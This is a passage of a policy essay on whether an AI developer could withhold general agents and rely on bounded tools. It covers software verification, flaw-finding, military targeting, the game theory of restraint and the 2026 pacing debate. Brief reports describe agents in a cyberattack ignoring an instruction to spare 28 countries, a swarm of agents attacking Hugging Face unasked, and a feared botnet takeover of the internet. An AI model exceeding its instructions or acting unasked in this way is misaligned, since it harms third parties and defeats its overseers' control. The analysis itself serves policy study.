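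Some important software already has such proofs. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language, describes how Microsoft is rewriting its core cryptographic library in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. An ordinary program translates the Rust code into Lean, where people can prove properties of the code. Verified software need not be slow. Amazon uses a verified component with more than 12,000 lines of proof in a privacy product, and on one task the component runs over twice as fast as a standard alternative.

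These are small pieces of the world's software. The research company Galois has a project to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux, which set up a type of private connection, in far less time than people would need by hand. That is about 0.003% of Linux's roughly 40 million lines. The nonprofit Atlas Computing expects AI to allow widespread verification "in years not decades".

It is less clear that bounded systems could do it that quickly. A system that can only edit a proof and run a checker is the limited kind of agent that a leader might allow for mathematics. Rewriting an operating system also involves deciding what each part should do and fixing whatever breaks, which is much closer to the work of a general coding agent. The blog kirancodes describes a recent Lean project that ten agents built autonomously. A leader could have people direct the rewriting instead, but that would take longer,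 and ARIA warns that agents already write software much faster than anyone can verify it.

Verification also has limits that more AI can't remove. A proof doesn't protect a system if the engineers specified the wrong property or the hardware leaks information. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin sees AI-assisted verification as path to safer Ethereum code*, Buterin accepts both points and suggests that developers verify small "security cores" strictly and treat the rest more flexibly. Verifying only these cores strictly is more realistic for a leader without agents. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes starting with the systems that people depend on for banking, energy and private messages.

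### Finding flaws and fixing them

Until most software has such proofs, defenders have to find and repair its flaws before attackers use them. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos Preview, a general model it released only to selected organisations, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious.

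Repair was much slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Many of the reports were recent, so the number of fixes was bound to rise. But if maintainers fixed only 75 a month, they would need more than four years to fix the roughly 3,900 serious flaws that Anthropic expected to confirm.

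Companies fixed their own code far faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers, who have to coordinate each fix with whoever reported the flaw. A government could therefore speed up repairs by paying maintainers, even without better AI. A predictor could also read code, point out flaws and suggest fixes for a programmer to test. It is uncertain how well this would work, because the impressive results come from general models that can also run programs.

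Attackers face fewer delays. On 31 August one person used a few hundred agents to attack PaperCut, software that manages printers in schools and offices. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that the first break-in came less than four hours after the agents started work and four days after the flaws became public. According to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, 11 organisations were breached within 26 seconds. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) counts 440 breached servers in 48 countries. The agents ignored an instruction to spare 28 countries. They ran on a cheap model with published weights, and a leading American company would not have prevented the attack by withholding all its own agents.

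Developers usually keep a flaw secret until they have a fix, but secrecy now offers less protection. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw before the public fix, from only a rough idea of what it was. In October, attackers were trying to exploit flaws in PHP, the language used by about 70% of websites, 12 hours before the fix came out.

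Attackers had gained most of this lead before agents arrived. Ezra and Zhang cite figures from the security company Mandiant showing that attacks came an average of 63 days after disclosure in 2018–19, five days after it in 2023, and seven days before it by 2025. Professional attackers caused most of that change, and agents now let amateurs attack as early.

To withstand an attack that comes before the fix, a defender must already have software without the flaw, or a network in which one break-in does little damage. Installing fixes faster helps only once a fix exists, and even then many organisations are slow to install it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts 59 days after Microsoft had published the fix. Some equipment never gets a fix. This autumn, attackers hit supermarket refrigeration controllers that their makers no longer update.

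In the longer term, AI may favour defenders. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects that after a "critical window of risk", developers will build flaw-finding into their daily work and make code harder to exploit than ever. During that window, a leader with only bounded systems would repair flaws more slowly than a rival with agents.

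### The factoring records and the Binance theft

Coding agents can also help attackers by making known methods easier to use. RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into two primes. The record for a public set of challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Cook (2026) reported in *New RSA number factored* that Eric Lu, who works at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, used AI agents to help factor an 862-bit number from the set on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* that an 896-bit number had been factored with Claude.

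Claude's contribution was engineering. Weis used it to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, the chips that also run AI, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. Factoring the 896-bit number took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of some 1,100 chips running throughout. By the standard formula for how this work grows, a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much computation, or 900 GPU-years, which 10,000 chips could complete in just over a month. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take tens of billions of times as much as the 896-bit number. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers it out of reach for ordinary computers.

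Defenders can protect themselves by replacing short keys, which requires an inventory and some upgrades but no agent. A new mathematical method could still threaten longer keys, but *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest result is theoretical and does not threaten today's encryption. Organisations can prepare for a real breakthrough by switching to encryption that doesn't depend on factoring.

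The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is harder to interpret. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

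Ezra and Zhang note that the thieves got in through one engineer's laptop and needed no new software flaw. They still count the theft as evidence of AI's effect, because they think AI makes every step of an attack easier. The security executive Ori Segal disagrees, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance.

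If Segal is right, the theft strengthens the case for bounded systems, because an internal tool with fewer permissions would have been less useful to the thieves. Ezra and Zhang may still be right about attacks in general, since AI can make months of deception take much less effort. But there is no public evidence that it did so here, and a defensive agent on Binance's network might have given the thieves an even more useful system to hijack.

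### Defending against disease

Bounded systems suit biological defence because much of it consists of narrow prediction problems and physical equipment. For detection, laboratories sequence genetic material from wastewater, and a model flags sequences that are new or quickly becoming more common. Early warning is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, a government that acts two weeks earlier faces about one twenty-fifth as many cases.

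Vaccine design is already fast. Moderna finalised the design of its Covid vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Most of the delay after design comes from trials and manufacturing, so a general agent that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved about two days. Narrow models can help more by finding designs that work against many variants, which researchers can test before an outbreak.

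Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They found that existing software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins, and worked with its makers on an update. The updated software caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers used computer predictions to judge which versions would work and did not make them, so the true rate for dangerous proteins could be different. At a 97% detection rate, a customer who placed 100 such orders would trigger about 97 alerts, so screening is much stronger if companies share alerts and investigate them.

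Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that ends in two months, mostly thanks to clean air, pocket virus testers and people who wear masks when a tester beeps. Such measures could plausibly stop an outbreak. If each patient would otherwise infect 2.5 others, filters that prevent 45% of infections would cut that number to about 1.4. If 60% of people then took precautions that halved their own risk of passing the virus on, it would fall to 0.96, so the outbreak would shrink. These defenses have to be in place beforehand, but none of them needs AI that acts on its own.

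### Approving targets at high speed

In war, the people who approve an AI's proposals may have very little time to review them. Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps people choose targets. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

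A military with enough staff could properly check even 1,000 targets a day. If each check takes 30 minutes, that requires 500 hours of checking, so about 21 people must be working at any moment. With only five, the military has to cut its strikes to 240 a day or its checks to about seven minutes each. Commanders in a war will be tempted to shorten the checks.

One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's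 CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the cause is still in dispute.

These accounts could all be largely true. The software could have worked as designed on an old record, and the person who approved the strike could have had no way to notice the record's age. Militaries also make such mistakes without AI, as when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, partly because of outdated maps. A faster system makes the same kind of mistake more often. If 1% of target records are wrong, 1,000 targets include ten errors. Reviewers might catch eight of them by consulting a separate source, but none if they see only what the system shows them.

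A targeting system can be a tool in the formal sense and still leave people little to decide. The officer sees a target, some supporting evidence and a request for approval, but not the targets or evidence that the system left out. Rejecting the target requires time and a reason that approving it does not. Such a system could rank near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale of autonomy, because it only displays a recommendation and a person orders the strike.

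For officers' approval to be a real check on strikes, a military would have to give them independent information and the authority to let a target go, then test them with planted errors during exercises. It would also have to carry out fewer strikes whenever it ran short of reviewers. A leader that sells targeting tools can't make its customers accept that military disadvantage.

### Where preparation is enough

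Bounded systems defend well when the outcome depends on preparation. They are less reliable when it depends on speed of reaction, though some fast reactions are narrow enough for a program without general abilities to handle. The table sorts the main tasks on this basis.

| Defensive task | What mostly decides the outcome | Are bounded systems enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing short encryption keys | Preparation | Yes |
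| Proving critical software secure | Preparation | Yes, if a sealed proof-writing loop is allowed |
| Cleaning indoor air and screening DNA orders | Preparation | Yes |
| Fixing flaws that nobody has exploited yet | Preparation, but time is short | Mostly, with enough maintainers |
| Shooting down a missile | Reaction speed | Yes, with a narrow automatic system |
| Removing an intruder that keeps changing its approach | Reaction speed | Doubtful |
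| Choosing targets in a fast war | Reaction speed | Only with fewer strikes or weaker approval |

Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that track and fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person. The strategy would allow these guns because they do only one thing. A bank can likewise let a program freeze a suspicious payment and ask a person about it afterwards.

An intruding agent is harder to stop because it can respond to whatever the defender does. If it takes a step every five seconds and a person needs ten minutes to approve each countermeasure, it takes 120 steps before each one is approved. The defender can authorise some responses in advance, such as disconnecting any computer that behaves strangely. But in a hospital with 10,000 computers, a false alarm rate of 0.1% a day would disconnect ten healthy ones each day, perhaps including some being used to treat patients.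 A better predictor would reduce the false alarms but still couldn't improvise as the intruder does, so the hospital would depend more on separate networks and good backups.

### Giving agents to selected defenders

A leader could try to fill this gap by building a general agent and giving only trusted defenders access to it. Project Glasswing is the best evidence for this approach. Cloudflare, which protects websites, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and judged the model's false alarm rate to be lower than human testers'. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

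Smaller organisations would benefit only indirectly. Half of the PaperCut victims were schools, which are unlikely to be among the chosen defenders. Schools would gain if the makers of their software used the agent to find flaws before attackers did, but they would still have to install the fixes, and they would have no agent monitoring their networks during an attack.

Restricted access also departs from the strategy, because the leader has to build what it meant to withhold. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models, but it looked forward to a general release once it had developed better safeguards. A leader that wanted to keep withholding agents would have to resist a general release even though it already had a finished product and satisfied users. A state could buy access from a foreign developer instead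 of building agents itself, but its defences would then depend on a company that had rejected the strategy.

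## Judging whether the pressure to build agents has gone

The stability claim depends on how much more a developer would gain by building agents, so high sales of bounded systems do not show that the pressure to build agents has gone. A leader has to compare that extra gain with what the developer expects to lose by building agents.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks that building general agents carries a 10% risk of an accident in which it would lose 200. Its expected loss is 20, so building them is worthwhile for the developer if the marginal gain is more than 20.

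| Situation | Value of tools | Value of agents | Marginal gain | Does building pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tools | 70 | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Better tools | 85 | 100 | 15 | No |
| Both twice as valuable | 170 | 200 | 30 | Yes |

Improving the tools from 70 to 85 removes the developer's reason to build agents. But if general progress in AI then doubles the value of both tools and agents, the reason returns, even though tools still provide 85% of what agents would. To deter a developer from building agents worth 200, tools would have to provide more than 90% of the agents' value, and for agents worth 400, more than 95%.

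This assumes that the cost of an accident stays the same. More capable agents could probably do more damage, and if the expected cost doubled to 40 along with everything else, the developer would still abstain. But if better safety research halved the risk to 5%, the expected cost would fall to 10, and tools worth 85 would no longer be enough to make the developer abstain. That is a problem only if the developer wrongly believes the agents are safer.

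The developer may also not bear the whole loss. If three quarters of the damage fell on other people, the developer's expected cost would be only 5, and it would build even with the better tools available. The tools would deter it only if it bore more than 75% of the loss. This is one reason supporters such as Aguirre want strict liability.

### When a rival may build too

Now suppose that a developer without agents loses 25 if its rival has them, perhaps because it loses customers. With the better tools, the developer's results are:

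| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer abstains** | 85 | 60 |
| **Developer builds** | 80 | 80 |

The developer is better off abstaining if the rival abstains and building if the rival builds. The rival faces the same choice, so each abstains only if it trusts the other to. If the developer thinks the rival will build with probability q, abstaining is worth 85 − 25q on average. That is more than the 80 it gets from building only when q is below 20%, so it must be more than 80% sure that the rival will abstain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

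The table leaves out the danger that a rival's agents pose to everyone. If the developer would also lose 200 from an accident with the rival's agents, abstaining while the rival builds is worth only 40. If both build and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is 19%, and each is left with 62. The developer would now need to be about 81% sure that the rival will abstain, which is hardly different from before. An agreement to abstain becomes much more valuable, because each side is now 23 better off if both abstain than if both build, instead of 5.

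Restraint is harder when more developers could build agents. If ten could, and each independently had a 10% chance of deciding that it was worthwhile, the chance that at least one would build is 65%. The most optimistic developer effectively decides for all of them. But real developers choose repeatedly and can respond to each other, which makes restraint easier to sustain if they can see what happens inside each other's laboratories.

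The penalty for falling behind also matters. If it were 4 instead of 25, the developer with better tools would abstain whatever its rival did, as long as it ignored the danger from the rival's agents. Much of the disagreement about racing is about the size of this penalty.

### Customers, investors and staff

Customers want agents that save them work, but they also bear the losses when agents make mistakes. Suppose an agent saves a firm $60,000 a year in reviewers' time and makes a $1 million mistake once every 20 years. The mistakes cost $50,000 a year on average, so the firm gains only $10,000. If an insurer charged $70,000 a year to cover them, the firm would be better off keeping its reviewers. Insurers have begun to sell policies designed for AI, but it is still unsettled who should pay when an agent causes a loss. Clear rules on this could reduce demand for agents more than a slightly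 better tool would.

Investors push more consistently towards agents. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. That is about the yearly output of the United States and many times what businesses spend on software. A market that large makes sense mainly if AI can do work that employers now pay people to do. A company that sold only tools could still be very valuable, but not valuable enough for investors who had paid a price based on the larger market.

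Outsiders also expect enormous revenue. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 70% chance that the top two AI laboratories would be earning at a rate of more than $1 trillion a year in 2030, although only nine people had answered. Quartz reported that Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

Staff can increase or reduce the pressure to build agents. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, describes the public argument that followed. Recruits can influence companies more quietly. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.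 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some recruits name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

A leader that withheld agents would attract cautious engineers and lose some of those who most want to build agents. The engineers who left would take their skills to its rivals. The leader could therefore become more committed to withholding agents even as the strategy became less stable overall.

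### Rival companies and rival states

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public discussion that Anthropic wants. The argument suits a company that wants to keep going, and Mowshowitz points out that a company can also set an example of good practice from second place. But the prediction about the front-runner is hard to fault, because a leader that stopped would leave its rivals with the same marginal gain and fewer competitors.

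Some of those rivals give their models away, and one such model ran the agents in the PaperCut attack. Suppose the best downloadable model is three months behind the best closed ones. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found, the downloadable model can handle tasks a little over half as long as the closed ones can. Many customers would accept the weaker model if the leader offered no agent.

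Such a lag doesn't reliably show how quickly others would advance if the leader stopped. It measures how long they take to reach a level that someone has already reached, partly by copying, and going further may take them longer. Even so, withdrawing today's agents would achieve little, because people can already download models that work as agents, and the leader could hope to influence only future ones.

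States also fear military defeat, and that fear grows if agents let an army act faster than people can approve its actions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A lead might be in one ability or in many, and might last weeks or years. Nobody has explained how a slightly better model becomes military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

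If this argument is right, the penalty for falling behind in the worked example is well below 25. The argument is persuasive for a small lead, since a state three months behind still has its factories and allies. It is weaker if agents speed up AI research, because a small lead could then grow. A government unsure which case it faces has reason to assume the worse one, so the pressure on states to build agents can last even if the penalty turns out to be small.

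### How bounded products help rivals

A leader that sells bounded systems may make agents easier for others to build, most clearly by helping them write code. Amodei claims in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. If a rival's agent project would take 12 months, 40% of it spent writing code, a tool that doubled coding speed would cut the project to 9.6 months. The leader would not get this benefit on an agent project it had given up.

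The leader is responsible only for the difference its product makes. If the rival could instead buy another coding tool that made programmers 1.8 times as fast, the project would take about 9.9 months. Refusing to sell would then delay the rival by about a week, which is probably not worth the lost revenue. If the leader's tool were far better than any other, the delay would be longer and refusing could be worthwhile.

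Rivals can also train their own models on a product's answers. DeepSeek tested this in January 2025 by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with its R1 model. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The same starting model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by large-scale reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

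Copying is also cheap. If an answer contained 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and the leader charged $10 per million tokens, 800,000 answers would cost $40,000. Companies forbid such copying in their terms of use, but enforcement is difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said they wanted to copy abilities such as coding and tool use.

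A predictor would give copiers less useful training data than an agent does. Its answers can teach another model chemistry or mathematics, but they contain no records of an AI carrying out long tasks, finding its mistakes and recovering. The leader could also hide the predictor's reasoning and publish only its conclusions. But that would make the answers harder for customers to check, which would weaken the human approval that the strategy depends on.

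Withholding general agents could also slow developers who copy them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. The effect is probably real, but its size depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and a rival that relied on copying would start to invest in its own methods.

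### Microsoft and China

Microsoft came close to announcing the strategy. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the Microsoft AI division, proposed very capable systems that serve people, stay within limits and mostly address particular problems, rather than an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. Its examples included medicine and clean energy.

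Microsoft's medical diagnostic system has a narrow purpose but depends on a general language model. The model plays a panel of doctors who order tests and discuss the results. In Microsoft's tests on difficult published cases, the system reached the right diagnosis about 85% of the time, compared with 20% for practising doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference books.

In April 2026 Microsoft AI released models for transcription, speech and images, which fit the statement well. But less than two weeks after the statement, Microsoft announced Agent 365, software that businesses use to manage large numbers of agents, and its subsidiary GitHub sells coding agents. One division's restraint therefore did not become company policy, and customers who wanted agents could buy them from Microsoft.

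The AI applications that China's government wants include agents. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target for new smart devices and agents to be in use across more than 70% of the relevant market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese companies also build the strongest general models that anyone can download, and the head of Alibaba said in 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence. The government does talk less about superintelligence than American companies do and more about using AI in industry, which some observers take as a sign that a major state might be content with tools. This emphasis may reduce China's interest in being first, but it does not reduce the marginal gain from agents.

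No leading developer has given up general agents, and even LawZero is researching agentic extensions. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model from the public, and Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is only sometimes true. Such choices suggest a company will accept a moderate loss for safety, but they all concern when and to whom it sells a system it has already built.

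### The 2026 debate on pacing

Since July 2026 the companies that build agents have discussed slowing down. The debate began when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed an open letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. As Stan (2026) explains in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the letter asks the American government to support the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, meaning AI that builds better AI, but doesn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

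In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

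Agents are central to both reasons, but none of Amodei's three steps would replace them with bounded systems. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, then limits that companies in democratic countries agree on, then an attempt at global coordination. He also says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Amodei treats the existence of agents as the reason a slowdown is worthwhile. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act coherently in the world and researchers could learn little from them about the dangers. He writes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a serious objection to withholding in the strict sense, because a leader with no agents would have to study other people's and might learn more slowly how to make them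 safe. The objection is weaker if the leader withholds only stronger agents, since it could still study the present ones.

Lifland and colleagues, at the AI Futures Project, offered more precise limits in August. These are their four options:

- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company publishes. Only 5% would be left for everything else.
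- A rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if its training finished some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- A cap on total risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors to estimate it.

The first two options slow the race but don't make tools more attractive to customers, because companies can still sell the agents they have. The nine-month rule restricts what companies do with agents. At METR's doubling time, it would leave AI researchers with models that can handle tasks less than a fifth as long as those the newest models can handle.

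The risk cap fits the strategy best. A company close to its limit could offer more bounded systems than agents if assessors found the bounded ones safer, so the company itself would lose out by choosing the more dangerous systems. Lifland and colleagues expect the cap to give companies a reason to use safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. But the risk estimates would be subjective, and the example limit of 1% a month is loose, since it adds up to about 11% a year.

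The other companies responded warmly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei on the need for pacing and promised to give independent evaluators similar access. Reece (2026) reproduces his reply in *Pacing the frontier*. Karpf says Elon Musk was favourable too. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and thinks technologies develop in whichever direction makes money unless regulation changes what is profitable. This view is close to the marginal-gain argument, and it implies that sincere statements by company leaders are weak evidence that the pressure has fallen.

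Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and Chinese reactions to the essay were hostile. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry took the essay as further proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, said Amodei accepted that pacing would need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

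Their criticism raises a real difficulty for any agreement. In the worked example, each side has to be about 80% sure of the other's restraint, and restrictions meant to slow one side down make that side less likely to trust the other. Amodei would answer that the restrictions reduce how much the United States would lose if China built agents anyway. Both can be true, so a government may have to choose between lowering the confidence it needs in the other side and building trust between them.

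American companies also face a legal obstacle. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are legally challenging and will need government support. Antitrust law, for example, restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. These restrictions would not stop a leading company from deciding on its own to withhold agents.

### Whether tools would lose in the market

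Gwern and Yudkowsky expected people to remove humans from any process where consulting them was not worth the trouble. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, makes a stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). It accepts that AI will often assist workers while its abilities are limited, but expects that in the long run, systems that fully replace workers will be so much more competitive that someone is bound to build them. In its view, the only real choice is whether to build them oneself or wait for others to do it.

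Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on that interest. The argument is weakest where the law requires human workers. Automatic systems do most of the flying on airliners, and airlines would save money with one pilot, but regulators still require two. This counts against the claim that replacement is inevitable, but it does not suggest that tools would win an open market, because governments enforce the two-pilot rule.

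Supporters of tool AI increasingly accept this. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, made a podcast with its head, Aguirre, called *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. The podcast's description pairs tools with liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, has published the fullest account of a world that chose tool AI over general agents. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its Tool AI scenario in 2025 after interviewing experts including Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek and researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The scenario, in *AI Pathways*, runs to 2035 and describes advanced, controllable and often narrow systems that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. The institute presents it as a starting point for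 criticism, not a prediction.

According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the Foresight Institute launch post, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a tool AI future, "at least for the near term". The post's author replied that people saw tools mainly as an interim solution that would leave humanity free to build AGI later, and that they might have responded differently to a permanent commitment. The experts were asked which future they would like, not which one companies have reason to build. Foresight also chose interviewees for their interest in the subject.

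Foresight and Metaculus opened a series of forecasting questions on milestones in the scenario and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. The questions stay open until 2030. On a much larger Metaculus question, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of February 2033 for the first general AI system, with a range from 2029 to 2041. If they are right, such a system is more likely than not to exist before the scenario ends. A general system need not be an agent, so a world of general predictors would still be possible.

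### What polls measure

The reader who quoted the experts' preference contrasted it with an Effective Altruism Forum poll in which only one of 39 people chose banning AI agents. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* offered 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence to the strictest limits, and random choices would have given each about two votes. "Ban AI agents" was the thirteenth position, so people who supported a ban on agents but wanted a stricter policy would have chosen a later option. The reader also noted that the wording suggested a permanent ban.

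Larger polls cover superhuman AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. The pollsters reached people by text message and through a panel, and the reported margin of error is 2.2 percentage points.

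The Future of Life Institute published the results alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support that figure, because people who did not endorse the status quo may have wanted something milder than an end to the race, or had no opinion.

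An earlier poll by a company with no such campaign found similar support for caution. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* surveyed 1,509 American adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025. It asked about temporarily pausing systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place". About 67% were in favour, 16% opposed and 17% unsure. The question began by saying that some experts had proposed the idea, and it gave no argument against it, which may have raised support.

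In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), more Americans were concerned than excited about AI, yet 51% had used it to research topics they were curious about. People can worry about a technology and still buy it. None of these questions required respondents to choose between a tool and an agent, or to give up money or convenience. The polls therefore suggest that a law restricting superhuman AI could be popular, but they provide little evidence about whether demand for agents would fade without one.

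### Tests a leader could apply

A leader can look for the marginal gain more directly in what buyers, engineers and rivals do. The table lists six signs the leader could track every few months.

| What to measure | Sign that pressure is falling | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra amount buyers pay for a rival's agent over a tool for the same job, after counting reviewers' time | The premium shrinks in every large industry | Rivals may sell agents below cost to win customers |
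| Share of the leader's products that customers run inside scaffolds | The share falls while customers remain free to do it | Customers may have moved to a rival's agents |
| Requests to shorten or switch off human approval steps | Requests become rare, and approvers still catch planted errors | People may approve everything without reading it |
| Rivals' spending on training models for long tasks | Spending falls while their other AI spending grows | Companies can hide it or describe it as something else |
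| Where departing engineers go | Few leave to build agents | The ones who wanted to may already have left |
| Capable developers that could lawfully build stronger agents | They choose not to, and inspectors can confirm it | They may be waiting for cheaper chips |

Averages would mislead in all of these measurements. Suppose 95 of 100 potential developers would each gain 5 from agents and the other five would each gain 100. The average gain is 9.75, below the expected cost of 20 in the worked example, but five developers would still build them. The leader should therefore look for the industries and countries with the largest gains, such as finance, AI research and the armed forces, and judge the pressure by those.

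A leader should also repeat the tests after every major advance in AI, because a general improvement can widen the gap between agents and tools without making tools worse. It could choose 50 real jobs and have skilled users do them with its best tool, then with the best agent on sale, counting all the time people spent. If the tool provided 85% of the agent's value in both January and July, but the value of the work had doubled, the leader should record that the pressure had risen, because the missing 15% would be worth twice as much. It should set its thresholds in advance, since a company that profits from tools will be tempted to find that tools are enough.

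A legal ban makes the last test in the table harder to interpret. If developers abstain because of a ban, their restraint is evidence that the ban works, but they may still want agents as much as before. The leader would then have to look at what people do to get around the ban or end it. Rising prices for smuggled chips, companies moving to countries without the ban, and heavy lobbying to repeal it would mean that agents were still worth more than the tools people were allowed to use.
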